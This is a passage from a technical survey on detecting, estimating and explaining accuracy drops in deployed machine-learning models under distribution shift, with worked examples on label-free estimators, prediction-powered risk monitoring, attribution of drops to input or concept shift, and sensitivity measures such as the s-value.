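| Tests on the model's output probabilities | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |

With 200 inputs per batch, D3M caught 99% of the heart-disease batches and all of the tumour batches. With small batches, its results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50 heart patients.

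These figures are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the harmful shift, which a hospital can't do before the shift happens. They also counted only training runs with a measured false alarm rate below 10%. A hospital could copy this second step by checking the false alarm rate on familiar data and recalibrating if it is too high.

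A third test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. The false alarm level was 5% and each batch had 200 patients. From 2018 to 2021 the patients changed but the model's performance barely did, and D3M gave few false alarms. In another version, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the other monitors. This was an easy case because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

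### Where label-free estimates stand

Newer estimators have reduced the average error without removing the dependence on the type of shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine existing methods and variants with their own, FRAP, on 18 shifted image collections. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in points, for some of them:

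| Method | All 18 collections | New photographs similar to CIFAR-10 | Shifted handwritten digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between models | 14.9 | 7.0 | 25.1 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

(Optimal transport measures how much probability one would have to move to make the model's predictions match the label frequencies in the training data.)

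FRAP uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The main version uses CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. FRAP rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the confidence of the model under study, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It scores each input by how well the prediction of the model under study fits this average, and sets a threshold on the scores as ATC does.

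It was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18 collections, but simple average confidence did six times better on the shifted digits. Li and colleagues say its success depends on how well the foundation model generalises to the new data. But their check suggests CLIP isn't the only reason for the gains. When they replaced its predictions with random ones, the average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

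An average error of 6.5 points is also large in practice. In the A/B example, accuracy drops by 12 points, and with that error the estimated loss could easily be 5 or 19 points.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the logits rather than the softmax probabilities. It places reference points, or anchors, among the logits from labelled data, and learns their positions and strengths from the model's correct and incorrect predictions on that data. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is right. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the new inputs.

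ALSA's estimates were accurate when the mix of groups changed. On two such shifts in Amazon reviews, they were off by 1.0 and 1.2 points, compared with almost 6 for ATC. On artificially corrupted photographs, ALSA was less accurate than older methods. Its error was 4.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 for ATC, and 6.6 points on the CIFAR-100 version, compared with 2.4 for optimal transport. One possible reason is that ALSA measures distance by the angle between two sets of logits. Logits of 8 and 2 have the same direction as logits of 4 and 1, so ALSA treats them alike, even though softmax gives confidences of 99.8% and 95%. If corruption mainly shrinks the logits, ALSA would not detect the change.

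Average confidence can also stay high when a model wrongly puts nearly everything into a few classes, such as when it confidently calls every animal a cat. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures and found that those based on confidence, including ATC, worked well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but were weaker for some models on photographs of bird species and on ImageNet-3D. The best measure overall was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. After scaling, it is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally. With ten classes, it is 0.32 if the model is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.1 if it always spreads its probability evenly.

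The nuclear norm tracks accuracy but doesn't estimate it directly, so developers need some labelled test sets to convert one into the other. It can also be misleading when the classes really have become very unequal in size. If nearly all the animals are now cats, a good model should mostly predict "cat", which lowers the nuclear norm even though the predictions are correct.

Other recent work tries to cover more situations. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) corrects the model's confidence separately for each class, because networks are often most overconfident when some classes are rare. Its tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures such as F1. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator on many models with known accuracy under known shifts, then uses it to predict the accuracy of a new model. A company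 with no labelled examples could use this to choose a model that turns questions into database queries. The method assumes that the new model and shift resemble those in the evaluator's training data, which is hard to check without labels.

### Adding a few true labels

A small random sample of labeled cases from deployment is enough to estimate accuracy without assuming a type of shift, but the estimate is imprecise. With 200 labels and a true error rate of 12%, its standard error is 2.3 percentage points.

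Prediction-powered inference improves on this by combining the true labels with a much larger number of machine labels, which another model supplies. Write y for the true label, ỹ for the machine label and f(x) for the prediction under test. The risk can then be split in two:

average ℓ(f(x), y) = average ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + average [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), ỹ)].

The first part is the error rate according to the machine labels. It needs no true labels, so it can be calculated on thousands of inputs. The second part is the average error that the machine labels introduce into that rate, and the few inputs with true labels are enough to estimate it.

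Suppose a clinic has machine labels for 10,000 inputs and they put the model's error rate at 8%. Doctors check another 200 inputs. By the doctors' labels, the model is wrong on 24 of them, or 12%. By the machine labels, it is wrong on 17 of the same 200, or 8.5%. The machine labels therefore understate the error rate by 3.5 points, and the corrected estimate is

8% + (12% − 8.5%) = 11.5%.

The estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are bad, because the correction measures how bad they are. Their quality affects only the precision. Suppose 15 answers are wrong according to both the doctors and the machine labels, so the two differ on 11 of the 200 cases. The standard error is then about 1.7 points. Matching that without machine labels would take around 380 true labels. But if the 24 errors found by the doctors included none of the 17 answers marked wrong in the machine labels,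 the standard error would be 3.2 points, which is larger than with the 200 true labels alone.

A weight η solves this problem by multiplying both machine-label terms. With η = 0, the estimate uses only the true labels, and with η = 1 it is the formula above. The best value is

η = Cov(u, ũ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ũ)),

where u is the loss by true label, ũ is the loss by machine label, n is the number of true labels and N the number of other inputs. In the example with 15 shared errors, η is about 0.82 and the estimate becomes 11.6%. In the example with no shared errors, the covariance is negative, so the best permitted weight is 0.

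Prediction-powered inference also works under concept shift, because the true labels come from current cases. It doesn't work if the checked cases aren't representative. If doctors mainly check suspicious-looking predictions, they will find more errors than a random check would, and the correction will be too large. Slow labels also delay the estimate, so if an outcome takes 30 days to learn, the estimate describes the model's accuracy 30 days ago.

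### Alarms that stay valid over time

A hospital will want to repeat this check for as long as it uses the model. An ordinary test at the 5% level is designed for a single look at the data, and each additional look is another chance for a false alarm. After 10 equally spaced looks at a growing dataset, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and after 100 looks it is about 37%. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

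The solution is a confidence bound that holds at every time at once, known as an anytime-valid bound. It is wider than an ordinary bound, but the analyst can look as often as they like. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used such a bound to monitor risk. Their method compares the starting risk R_0, from a labelled reference set, with the running risk, which is the average risk over all the time since deployment. It calculates

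- an upper bound U_0 on the starting risk, which is wrong with probability at most δ_S
- a lower bound L_t on the running risk, which is wrong at any time at all with probability at most δ_T.

The alarm goes off when L_t > U_0 + τ, where τ is again the tolerated loss of performance. If the running risk never exceeds R_0 + τ, a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T over the whole life of the model. This limit holds however the data shift, so changes in the inputs that keep the running risk within the tolerance can't push the false alarm probability above it.

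The starting risk matters more than one might expect. A standard choice for the upper bound is

U_0 = (error rate on the reference set) + √( ln(1/δ_S) / (2n_0) ),

with n_0 labelled reference inputs. Take an error rate of 16%, 1,000 reference inputs, δ_S = 2.5% and a tolerance of 5 points. U_0 is then 20.3%, so L_t has to exceed 25.3%. If the model's error rate is 28% from the first day, the running average has to be precise to within 2.7 points. Even an ordinary bound of the same form would need about 2,500 deployment labels for that. With 10,000 reference inputs, it would need about 580. A hospital that can check 20 cases a day would wait four months in the first case and one month in the second. It seems well worth labelling more data before deployment, when there is less hurry.

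Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm if a model starts well. Suppose the error rate is 16% for the first 1,000 checked cases and 28% after that. The running average doesn't pass 21%, the tolerated level, until another 714 cases have been checked. The method is therefore best at finding lasting deterioration.

Other monitors follow the current risk more closely. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses "testing by betting". The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model's losses will exceed the permitted risk. If the risk is acceptable, the bets don't make money on average, so an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 1 in 20 chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

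*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the Podkopaev and Ramdas alarm with prediction-powered inference. At each step, the monitor receives a few inputs with true labels and a larger number without, and it uses the corrected estimate in place of the average over true labels. The estimate is still right on average, so the false alarm guarantee holds. If the machine labels are good, the estimate also varies less, so L_t lies closer to the true running risk and the alarm comes sooner. The monitor can adjust η over time, but it must choose each step's value using only earlier data.

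Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. They allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%, much looser than the usual 5%. In the first experiment, they monitored a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs and gradually added noise. A much larger network supplied the machine labels. In the second, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that also accepts images, on multiple-choice questions from medicine and other subjects. From step 200, they added harder questions that a larger model had got wrong.

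| Experiment | Risk passes the tolerated level | Alarm with machine labels | Alarm with true labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

The machine labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second, a modest gain that saved 30 to 40 true labels. Part of the benefit is lost because the corrected estimate for a single step has a wider range than an ordinary error, which loosens the bound. When η is 1, the estimate can range from −1 to 2, while an ordinary error is either 0 or 1.

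Better machine labels led to earlier alarms. For the question-answering model, the alarm came at step 509 on average with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model, and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that is now well behind the leading ones. Today's models might help more, but not more than true labels for all 16 inputs would.

The monitored model can supply the machine labels itself, but not for measuring the ordinary error rate, which would always be zero by those labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a squared loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. With this loss, the alarm on the noisy photographs came at about step 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone.

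They also ran the monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) without any true labels. The monitor was designed for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data while in use. In the experiment with noisy photographs, where the risk was estimated with the large network's labels, it never raised an alarm during the test. One true label per step was enough to avoid that failure.

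The basic method is already available in MAPIE, an open-source software library.

### Making such tests standard in healthcare

Dolin and colleagues argue that tests with explicit limits on their error rates should be standard for AI in digital health. Clinicians now often check models by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. Formal tests would also give reproducible results, which fits the emphasis that the FDA and the US standards institute, NIST, put on monitoring after deployment. Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores. They deliberately leave out language models because, they say, monitoring is still unsolved even for these simpler models.

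They propose running their two tests in sequence, so that a hospital tests performance only after finding a change in the data, and then looks for the groups of patients most affected. This saves labels when the inputs change, but it's less suitable for concept shift, because detecting a change in the relation between inputs and answers already requires labels, which the hospital could use to test performance directly. It therefore seems better to continuously collect labels for a small random sample and use input tests to decide when to collect more.

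Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group. In the A/B example with the original 80/20 mix, accuracy on B could fall from 60% to 45% while overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. Monitoring B separately would address this, but only one in five randomly chosen cases comes from B. The hospital would have to wait five times as long to get the same number of labels, or deliberately check more B cases.

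## Splitting a measured drop into its causes

When a monitor shows that accuracy has fallen, the right repair depends on the cause. If the mix of inputs has changed, developers can often retrain on the data they already have, giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become common, or collect more examples of those kinds. If the relation between input and correct answer has changed, the old labels are wrong for some current inputs, and reweighting them doesn't help. Developers then need new labels, or sometimes a new feature that accounts for the change. Many real drops have both causes, so developers need to work out how many points of accuracy were lost to each.

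### Why the order matters

Suppose the mix in the A/B example moves from 80/20 to 40/60, and a concept shift also cuts the model's accuracy on A from 90% to 80%. Accuracy on B stays at 60%. Overall accuracy falls 16 points, from 84% to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%.

One can split the 16 points by making the two changes one at a time:

| Order | Accuracy at each step | Points lost to the mix | Points lost to the relation |
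| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix first | 84% → 72% → 68% | 12 | 4 |
| Relation first | 84% → 76% → 68% | 8 | 8 |
| Average of both orders | | 10 | 6 |

The new mix alone would lower performance by 12 points and the decline on A alone would lower it by 8, for a total of 20. Together they lower it by only 16, because the decline on A matters less when A inputs are rarer. The two orders differ in which change's share is reduced by the 4-point difference, and the data can't determine which order is right.

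The choice of order can still affect a decision. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes a fixed order in which a bank first tests whether changes in its customers explain a scoring model's decline, then attributes whatever remains to the model itself. In the A/B example, this order would attribute 4 points of the loss to the changed relation, while the reverse order would attribute 8. A clinic that tolerated a 5-point loss from that cause would keep the model under the first order but not under the second.

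The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which feature attribution methods also use. They add up to the total drop and don't depend on picking one order. But weighting both orders equally is a convention, and the result doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. If the developers restored accuracy on A to 90% under the current mix, overall accuracy would rise from 68% to 72%, a gain of 4 points rather than 6. If the mix went back to 80/20 and the relation stayed as it is, the gain would be 8 points rather than 10. When choosing between repairs, it is better to calculate the effect of each one directly.

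### Comparing the relation on shared inputs

These calculations need the model's old and new accuracy on every kind of input. In real data, some inputs appear in only one of the two samples, so there is no way to compare their old and new relation to the answer. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the relation only on inputs that are common in both. Their method, DISDE, defines a shared distribution S of inputs:

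s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are large. Let R_old(S) be the model's average loss on inputs from S with the old relation between input and answer, and R_new(S) the same with the new relation. The rise in risk then has three parts:

- R_old(S) − R(P), the loss from harder inputs that were already in the training distribution and have become more common
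- R_new(S) − R_old(S), the loss from the changed relation
- R(Q) − R_new(S), the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In the A/B example, S is 64% A and 36% B. Accuracy falls from 84% to 79.2%, then to 72.8%, then to 68%, so the three parts of the drop are 4.8, 6.4 and 4.8 points. The mix accounts for the first and third parts, 9.6 points in total, and the relation accounts for the other 6.4. These figures are close to the Shapley values. If S is instead defined with s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the mix accounts for 9.3 points and the relation for 6.7.

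Nobody can draw samples from S, so DISDE reweights the old and new examples using a classifier trained on equal numbers of each to tell them apart. It weights each old example by its probability of being new, and each new example by its probability of being old. An A input is new with probability 1/3 and a B input with probability 3/4, so weighting the old examples turns their 80/20 mix of A and B into 64/36. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights can't exceed 1, so a few rare examples are less likely to dominate the estimate. The method requires labels from both periods.

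Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census records with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the loss, with a standard error of about 1, to concept shift, a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. It attributed only 0.8 and 1.4 points to its two terms for changes in the inputs. When they added education and retrained the model without any Maryland labels, using only West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

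The division between the two input terms is a weaker guide. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. Inputs that were rare in training accounted for 5.2 points of the drop, and familiar but harder ones for 2.0. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the larger rare-input term seemed to suggest that new data were needed. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the rare-input term was 17.2 points and the others were near zero. New data were necessary in that case because there were no older people to reweight.

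DISDE can also explain why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues studied a network that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that makes the network's internal features look alike in both periods. These are the points lost, with the features in place of the raw images:

| Cause | Ordinary training | DANN |
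| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar but harder features | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation between features and answer | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or new features | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features from the two periods more alike, but the same features went with different answers in each period, so the network's performance barely improved.

### Attribution along a causal graph

Developers often want to know more than whether the inputs or the relation changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among the steps of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a hospital, age might affect vital signs, and both might affect the risk of death. The joint distribution is then a product of mechanisms:

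p(age) × p(vital signs | age) × p(death | age, vital signs).

The method treats the switch from each old mechanism to its new one as a separate change, and these changes can happen in any order. For every combination of old and new mechanisms, it estimates the model's loss by importance weighting. A mechanism's attribution is the rise in loss when it switches from old to new, averaged over all possible orders. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, so larger graphs require approximations.

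The analyst has to know the graph and have data on all its variables. The mechanisms must also be able to change independently, and the old data must cover every case that the new mechanisms produce. If these assumptions hold and the weights are accurate, the attributions add up to the full drop, and a mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero.

Zhang and colleagues show that the same drop can require different attributions under different graphs. In the earlier X-ray example, the simple model that diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow lost 1.5 points of accuracy between summer and winter. The disease causes the shadow, so the graph should have an arrow from disease to image, and the whole loss is then attributed to the higher frequency of pneumonia. If an analyst draws the arrow from image to diagnosis instead, Shapley averaging attributes a loss of 5.1 points to the changed images and a gain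 of 3.6 to the changed relation between image and diagnosis. The net loss is still 1.5 points, so the analyst can't tell from the total that the graph is wrong. Zhang and colleagues say attributions from a wrong graph may still be reasonable, but they can spread one change over several mechanisms.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on patients from four hospitals in the Midwest and applied to patients from four in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to create a known age shift, and used only 250 patients from the South. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise). The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to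 the training data reduced the deterioration by 36.6%, more than retraining on the 250 southern patients alone or on both datasets merged. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find a large change that the researchers deliberately introduced, but the true shares of the other causes are unknown.

### Finding the features behind a concept shift

A clinic that knows only that "the relation has changed" still can't tell which part of its data to investigate. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the few features whose link to the answer has changed. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model h fixed and adds a correction:

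g(new average answer for x) = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_p x_p.

For a yes-or-no answer, g converts a probability into log-odds. SGShift chooses the values of δ that minimise

(average loss on labelled deployment data) + λ(|δ₁| + … + |δ_p|).

The penalty λ makes most corrections exactly zero, and the features with non-zero corrections are the candidate causes of the drop. Suppose the old model gives a patient with respiratory failure log-odds of 1 for being admitted, a probability of 73%. If the correction for respiratory failure is −0.8, the log-odds fall to 0.2, a probability of 55%.

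SGShift usually needs less data than training a second model on deployment data and comparing the two, because it has to learn only the difference. It assumes that a simple correction with few features can describe that difference. A variant called SGShift-K also generates fake "knockoff" copies of the features, which have the same correlations but no link to the answer once the real features are known. It selects a real feature only if the feature's correction stands out from its copy's, which limits false discoveries.

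Lyu and colleagues introduced concept shifts into three medical datasets and measured how well each method ranked the altered features above the others. When few features had changed, SGShift-K had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best of three alternatives in each case. Its AUROC was still 0.82 to 0.95 when more than 60% of the features had changed, which violates its assumption that few do. In the hospital cost dataset, it found over half of the altered features with 100 labelled deployment cases and over 85% with 500.

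On real shifts, where nobody knows the true answer, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a small correction could recover 90% of the lost performance. It did in all 87 cases where they moved income models between US states. Every correction used fewer than half of the features, and many used less than 5%. SGShift is therefore useful for repairing models, but a small correction can work even if the underlying change involved many features. For COVID-19 admissions before and after the Omicron variant, the top feature was respiratory failure, with a negative correction, which fits the medical evidence that Omicron infects the lungs less easily. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the features SGShift finds are causes.

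Sometimes the cause is a fault in the data. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new hospital's patients. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more than a chosen tolerance, then tests which features could explain the loss. The number of emergency visits ranked first as an explanation under both a change in inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, a pattern that can mean a variable's definition has changed. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from changed inputs.

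### How common is concept shift?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five datasets of tables with named columns. They found that changes in the relation usually accounted for most of the drop. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts models' new accuracy from their old accuracy:

| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share from the relation | R² |
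| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
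| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift themselves to get a clear change in inputs. The table also helps explain when the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found can fail. The two shifts with the best fit are also the two in which the relation changed least.

Liu and colleagues report in one passage that concept shift accounts for most of the drop in 80% of 169 pairs of places or periods, and in another that the figure is 87%. They also describe the 169 both as all the pairs in their main settings and as only those with a drop of more than 8 points. Based on their counts of states, cities and years, 169 seems to be the total. About 150 of the pairs come from a single US census survey, with one starting state for each of three tasks, so they are far from independent. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution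 Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the work to eight datasets but only 172 pairs. It again finds that concept shift is the most prevalent, and also that algorithms designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

How much of a drop counts as concept shift also depends on which variables the dataset includes. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, the relation between inputs and outcome had changed most for people with degrees in jobs such as management and teaching. Liu and colleagues guessed that language was involved and added each person's English proficiency to the data, which shrank the drop from about 10 points to about 2. Without that variable, a difference in language skills had looked like concept shift. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota, so an analyst has to find the missing variable separately for each new place.

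In other datasets, the main cause of the drop varies. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, change the inputs first and then the relation between inputs and outcome, much as economists have long split pay gaps between groups. They confirmed that the relation was the main cause for health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana. But when they applied a hospital's general readmission model to its heart-failure patients, accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the inputs were different. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss between hospitals in the Camelyon17 tissue data to the images rather than to the relation between image and diagnosis.

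Liu and colleagues expected this difference, because an image usually contains most of what is needed to label it, while a row in a table leaves out much of a person's situation. The finding is a good reason to suspect concept shift when a model based on social or economic records is used in a new place. It is weak evidence about images, and the study didn't test language models.

### Too little overlap or too few labels

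DISDE's relation term can be misleading if the old and new inputs barely overlap. Suppose the training data were 99% type A, the deployment inputs are 95% type B, and a concept shift has cut accuracy on B from 60% to 40%. The shared distribution, on which DISDE measures the change in relation, is then 83% A, although A makes up only 5% of current inputs. DISDE therefore attributes 3.4 points to the changed relation and most of the rest to inputs that were rare in training. Changing the mix first and then the relation would attribute 19 points to the relation, but this requires estimating the old accuracy on B from 1% of the training data. If the training data had no B inputs, no decomposition could show whether accuracy on B had changed, and DISDE doesn't apply when the old and new data share no inputs.

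Explaining a drop also takes more labels than detecting one. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. If the clinic has a large reference set and 200 labelled images from deployment, the standard error of the new accuracy is about 3.3 points, so the 16-point drop is obvious. But with the mix changed first, the changed relation accounts for only 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.5 to 10.5. The clinic couldn't rule out that the new mix explains the whole drop. It would need about 1,000 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the changed relation this way.

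Looking at A separately is more efficient. Of the 200 images, 80 come from A, where accuracy has fallen by 10 points, about three times the standard error expected if nothing had changed. This works because the clinic already knows that A is worth checking. If it had to search for the affected group, it might find one by chance. Singh and colleagues avoid this by finding a subgroup in one part of the data and testing it in another, which leaves fewer labels for the test. In a simulation with 8,000 labelled cases from each population, SHIFT detected a change in the relation confined to a small subgroup only 56% of the time.

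## Sensitivity analysis: how large a shift the model can take

Sensitivity analysis estimates in advance how far the data could change before the model's performance became unacceptable, whereas decomposition explains a drop that has already happened.

Sensitivity analysis comes in two kinds. In a perturbation test, the analyst changes the inputs in a known way, for example by darkening an image or rewording a question, and records how the output changes. In a worst-case analysis, the analyst sets only the permitted size of the change, and an algorithm searches for the change of that size that lowers performance the most. The model stays the same in both, so neither kind measures how much results differ between copies trained with different random seeds.

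### Worst-case risk and the smallest harmful shift

A worst-case search needs a measure of distance between distributions. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. For each input, the logarithm measures how much more common that input has become, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms over the deployment distribution. It is zero if P and Q are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

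Suppose the share of B inputs in the A/B example rises from 20% to 50%. Then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

One way to interpret this number is as evidence per input. A batch of five A and five B images is e^(10 × 0.223), or about 9 times, as likely under a 50/50 mix as under an 80/20 mix. With ten of each, it is about 87 times as likely. A shift of 0.22 nats is therefore large enough for a few dozen inputs to reveal it, while a shift of 0.002 nats would take thousands. (The population stability index that banks use is the sum of D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q).)

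The worst-case risk at distance ρ is the highest risk that any distribution within that distance can produce:

W(ρ) = largest R(Q) over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

The smallest harmful shift reverses this. It starts from a limit r on the risk and finds the nearest distribution that reaches it:

S(r) = smallest D(Q‖P) over all Q with R(Q) ≥ r.

If only the mix of groups can change, both are easy to read off for the A/B example:

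| Share of B | Accuracy | Divergence from the 80/20 mix (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 84% | 0 |
| 30% | 81% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 78% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.22 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.61 |

If the clinic needs at least 75% accuracy, the smallest harmful shift is 0.22 nats, and the actual shift to 60% B is much larger. No change in the mix can reduce accuracy below 60%.

The smallest harmful shift can differ greatly between models with the same test score. Two of the earlier models also scored 84%. The one that is right on all A inputs and 20% of B inputs falls to 75% after a shift of only 0.035 nats, when B's share reaches 31%. The other is right on 84% of each group, so its accuracy stays at 84% whatever B's share is.

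### The s-value

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) put the smallest harmful shift on a scale from 0 to 1. They designed the measure for statistical findings, such as a positive treatment effect. The s-value is exp(−D) for the nearest distribution under which the effect would be zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and 0 means that no reweighting of the data could. To apply the measure to accuracy, one can treat the margin above the 75% limit as the effect, which gives an s-value of e^(−0.223) = 0.80 in the A/B example.

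Finding it looks like a search through infinitely many distributions, but for an average it reduces to a search over one number, λ:

s = smallest value, over all λ, of the average of exp(λZ) over P.

Here Z is the margin above the limit, which is 0.15 for A inputs and −0.15 for B inputs. The average of exp(λZ) is 0.8e^(0.15λ) + 0.2e^(−0.15λ), which reaches its minimum of 0.8 at λ ≈ −4.6. The same λ gives the harmful distribution, because each input gets a weight proportional to exp(λZ). A inputs get 0.5 and B inputs get 2, which changes the mix of A and B inputs from 80/20 to 50/50.

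That calculation lets only the mix of groups shift, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler call its result a directional s-value. The general version can reweight any individual case, so it can make the model's errors more common within both groups. Z is then 0.25 for each right answer and −0.75 for each wrong one, and the s-value rises to 0.97, which means a shift of just 0.027 nats is enough to bring the mean of Z to zero.

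The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculated both for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets in which a fitted straight line has the same slope and the same p-value (0.002) although the points form very different patterns. In the first dataset, the points scatter around a line. The general s-value is 0.465, but the s-value that allows only the distribution of x to shift is 0. In the second, the points follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and both s-values are 0.63.

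As a rule of thumb, they treat an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they expect people to use the measure mainly for ranking. In the A/B example, 0.6 corresponds to B's share rising from 20% to about two-thirds, so any conclusion that fails before that point counts as unstable. That cutoff may be too strict for a clinic that isn't replacing its scanners.

A directional s-value can also guide data collection. If the estimated benefit of a job programme in New York is sensitive to participants' ages, someone planning the same programme in Boston can find out the average age of job seekers there and reweight the New York data to match it.

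### Allowing the data themselves to change

Reweighting can't produce an input that the original data lack, but a smudged lens, a typing error or a faulty sensor can. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows both reweighting and changes to the inputs at once.

Their method takes a trained model, a labelled dataset, a loss function and a risk limit r. It also needs two prices, θ₁ for altering an example and θ₂ for reweighting it. Turning an input x̂ with weight 1 into an input x with weight w costs

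θ₁ w ‖x − x̂‖² + θ₂ (w ln w − w + 1)₊,

where the first term is the squared distance the input moves and the second grows as the weight departs from 1. Labels can't change. The method looks for the cheapest set of alterations and weights that brings the weighted average loss up to r, while the weights still average 1. This again reduces to a search over one number, h, which sets how much the search values extra loss relative to cost:

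1. For each example, find the altered version with the highest value of h × loss − θ₁ × squared distance.
2. Weight each example by the exponential of that value divided by θ₂.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss. If it is below r, raise h, and if it is above r, lower h.
4. Repeat until the loss equals r.

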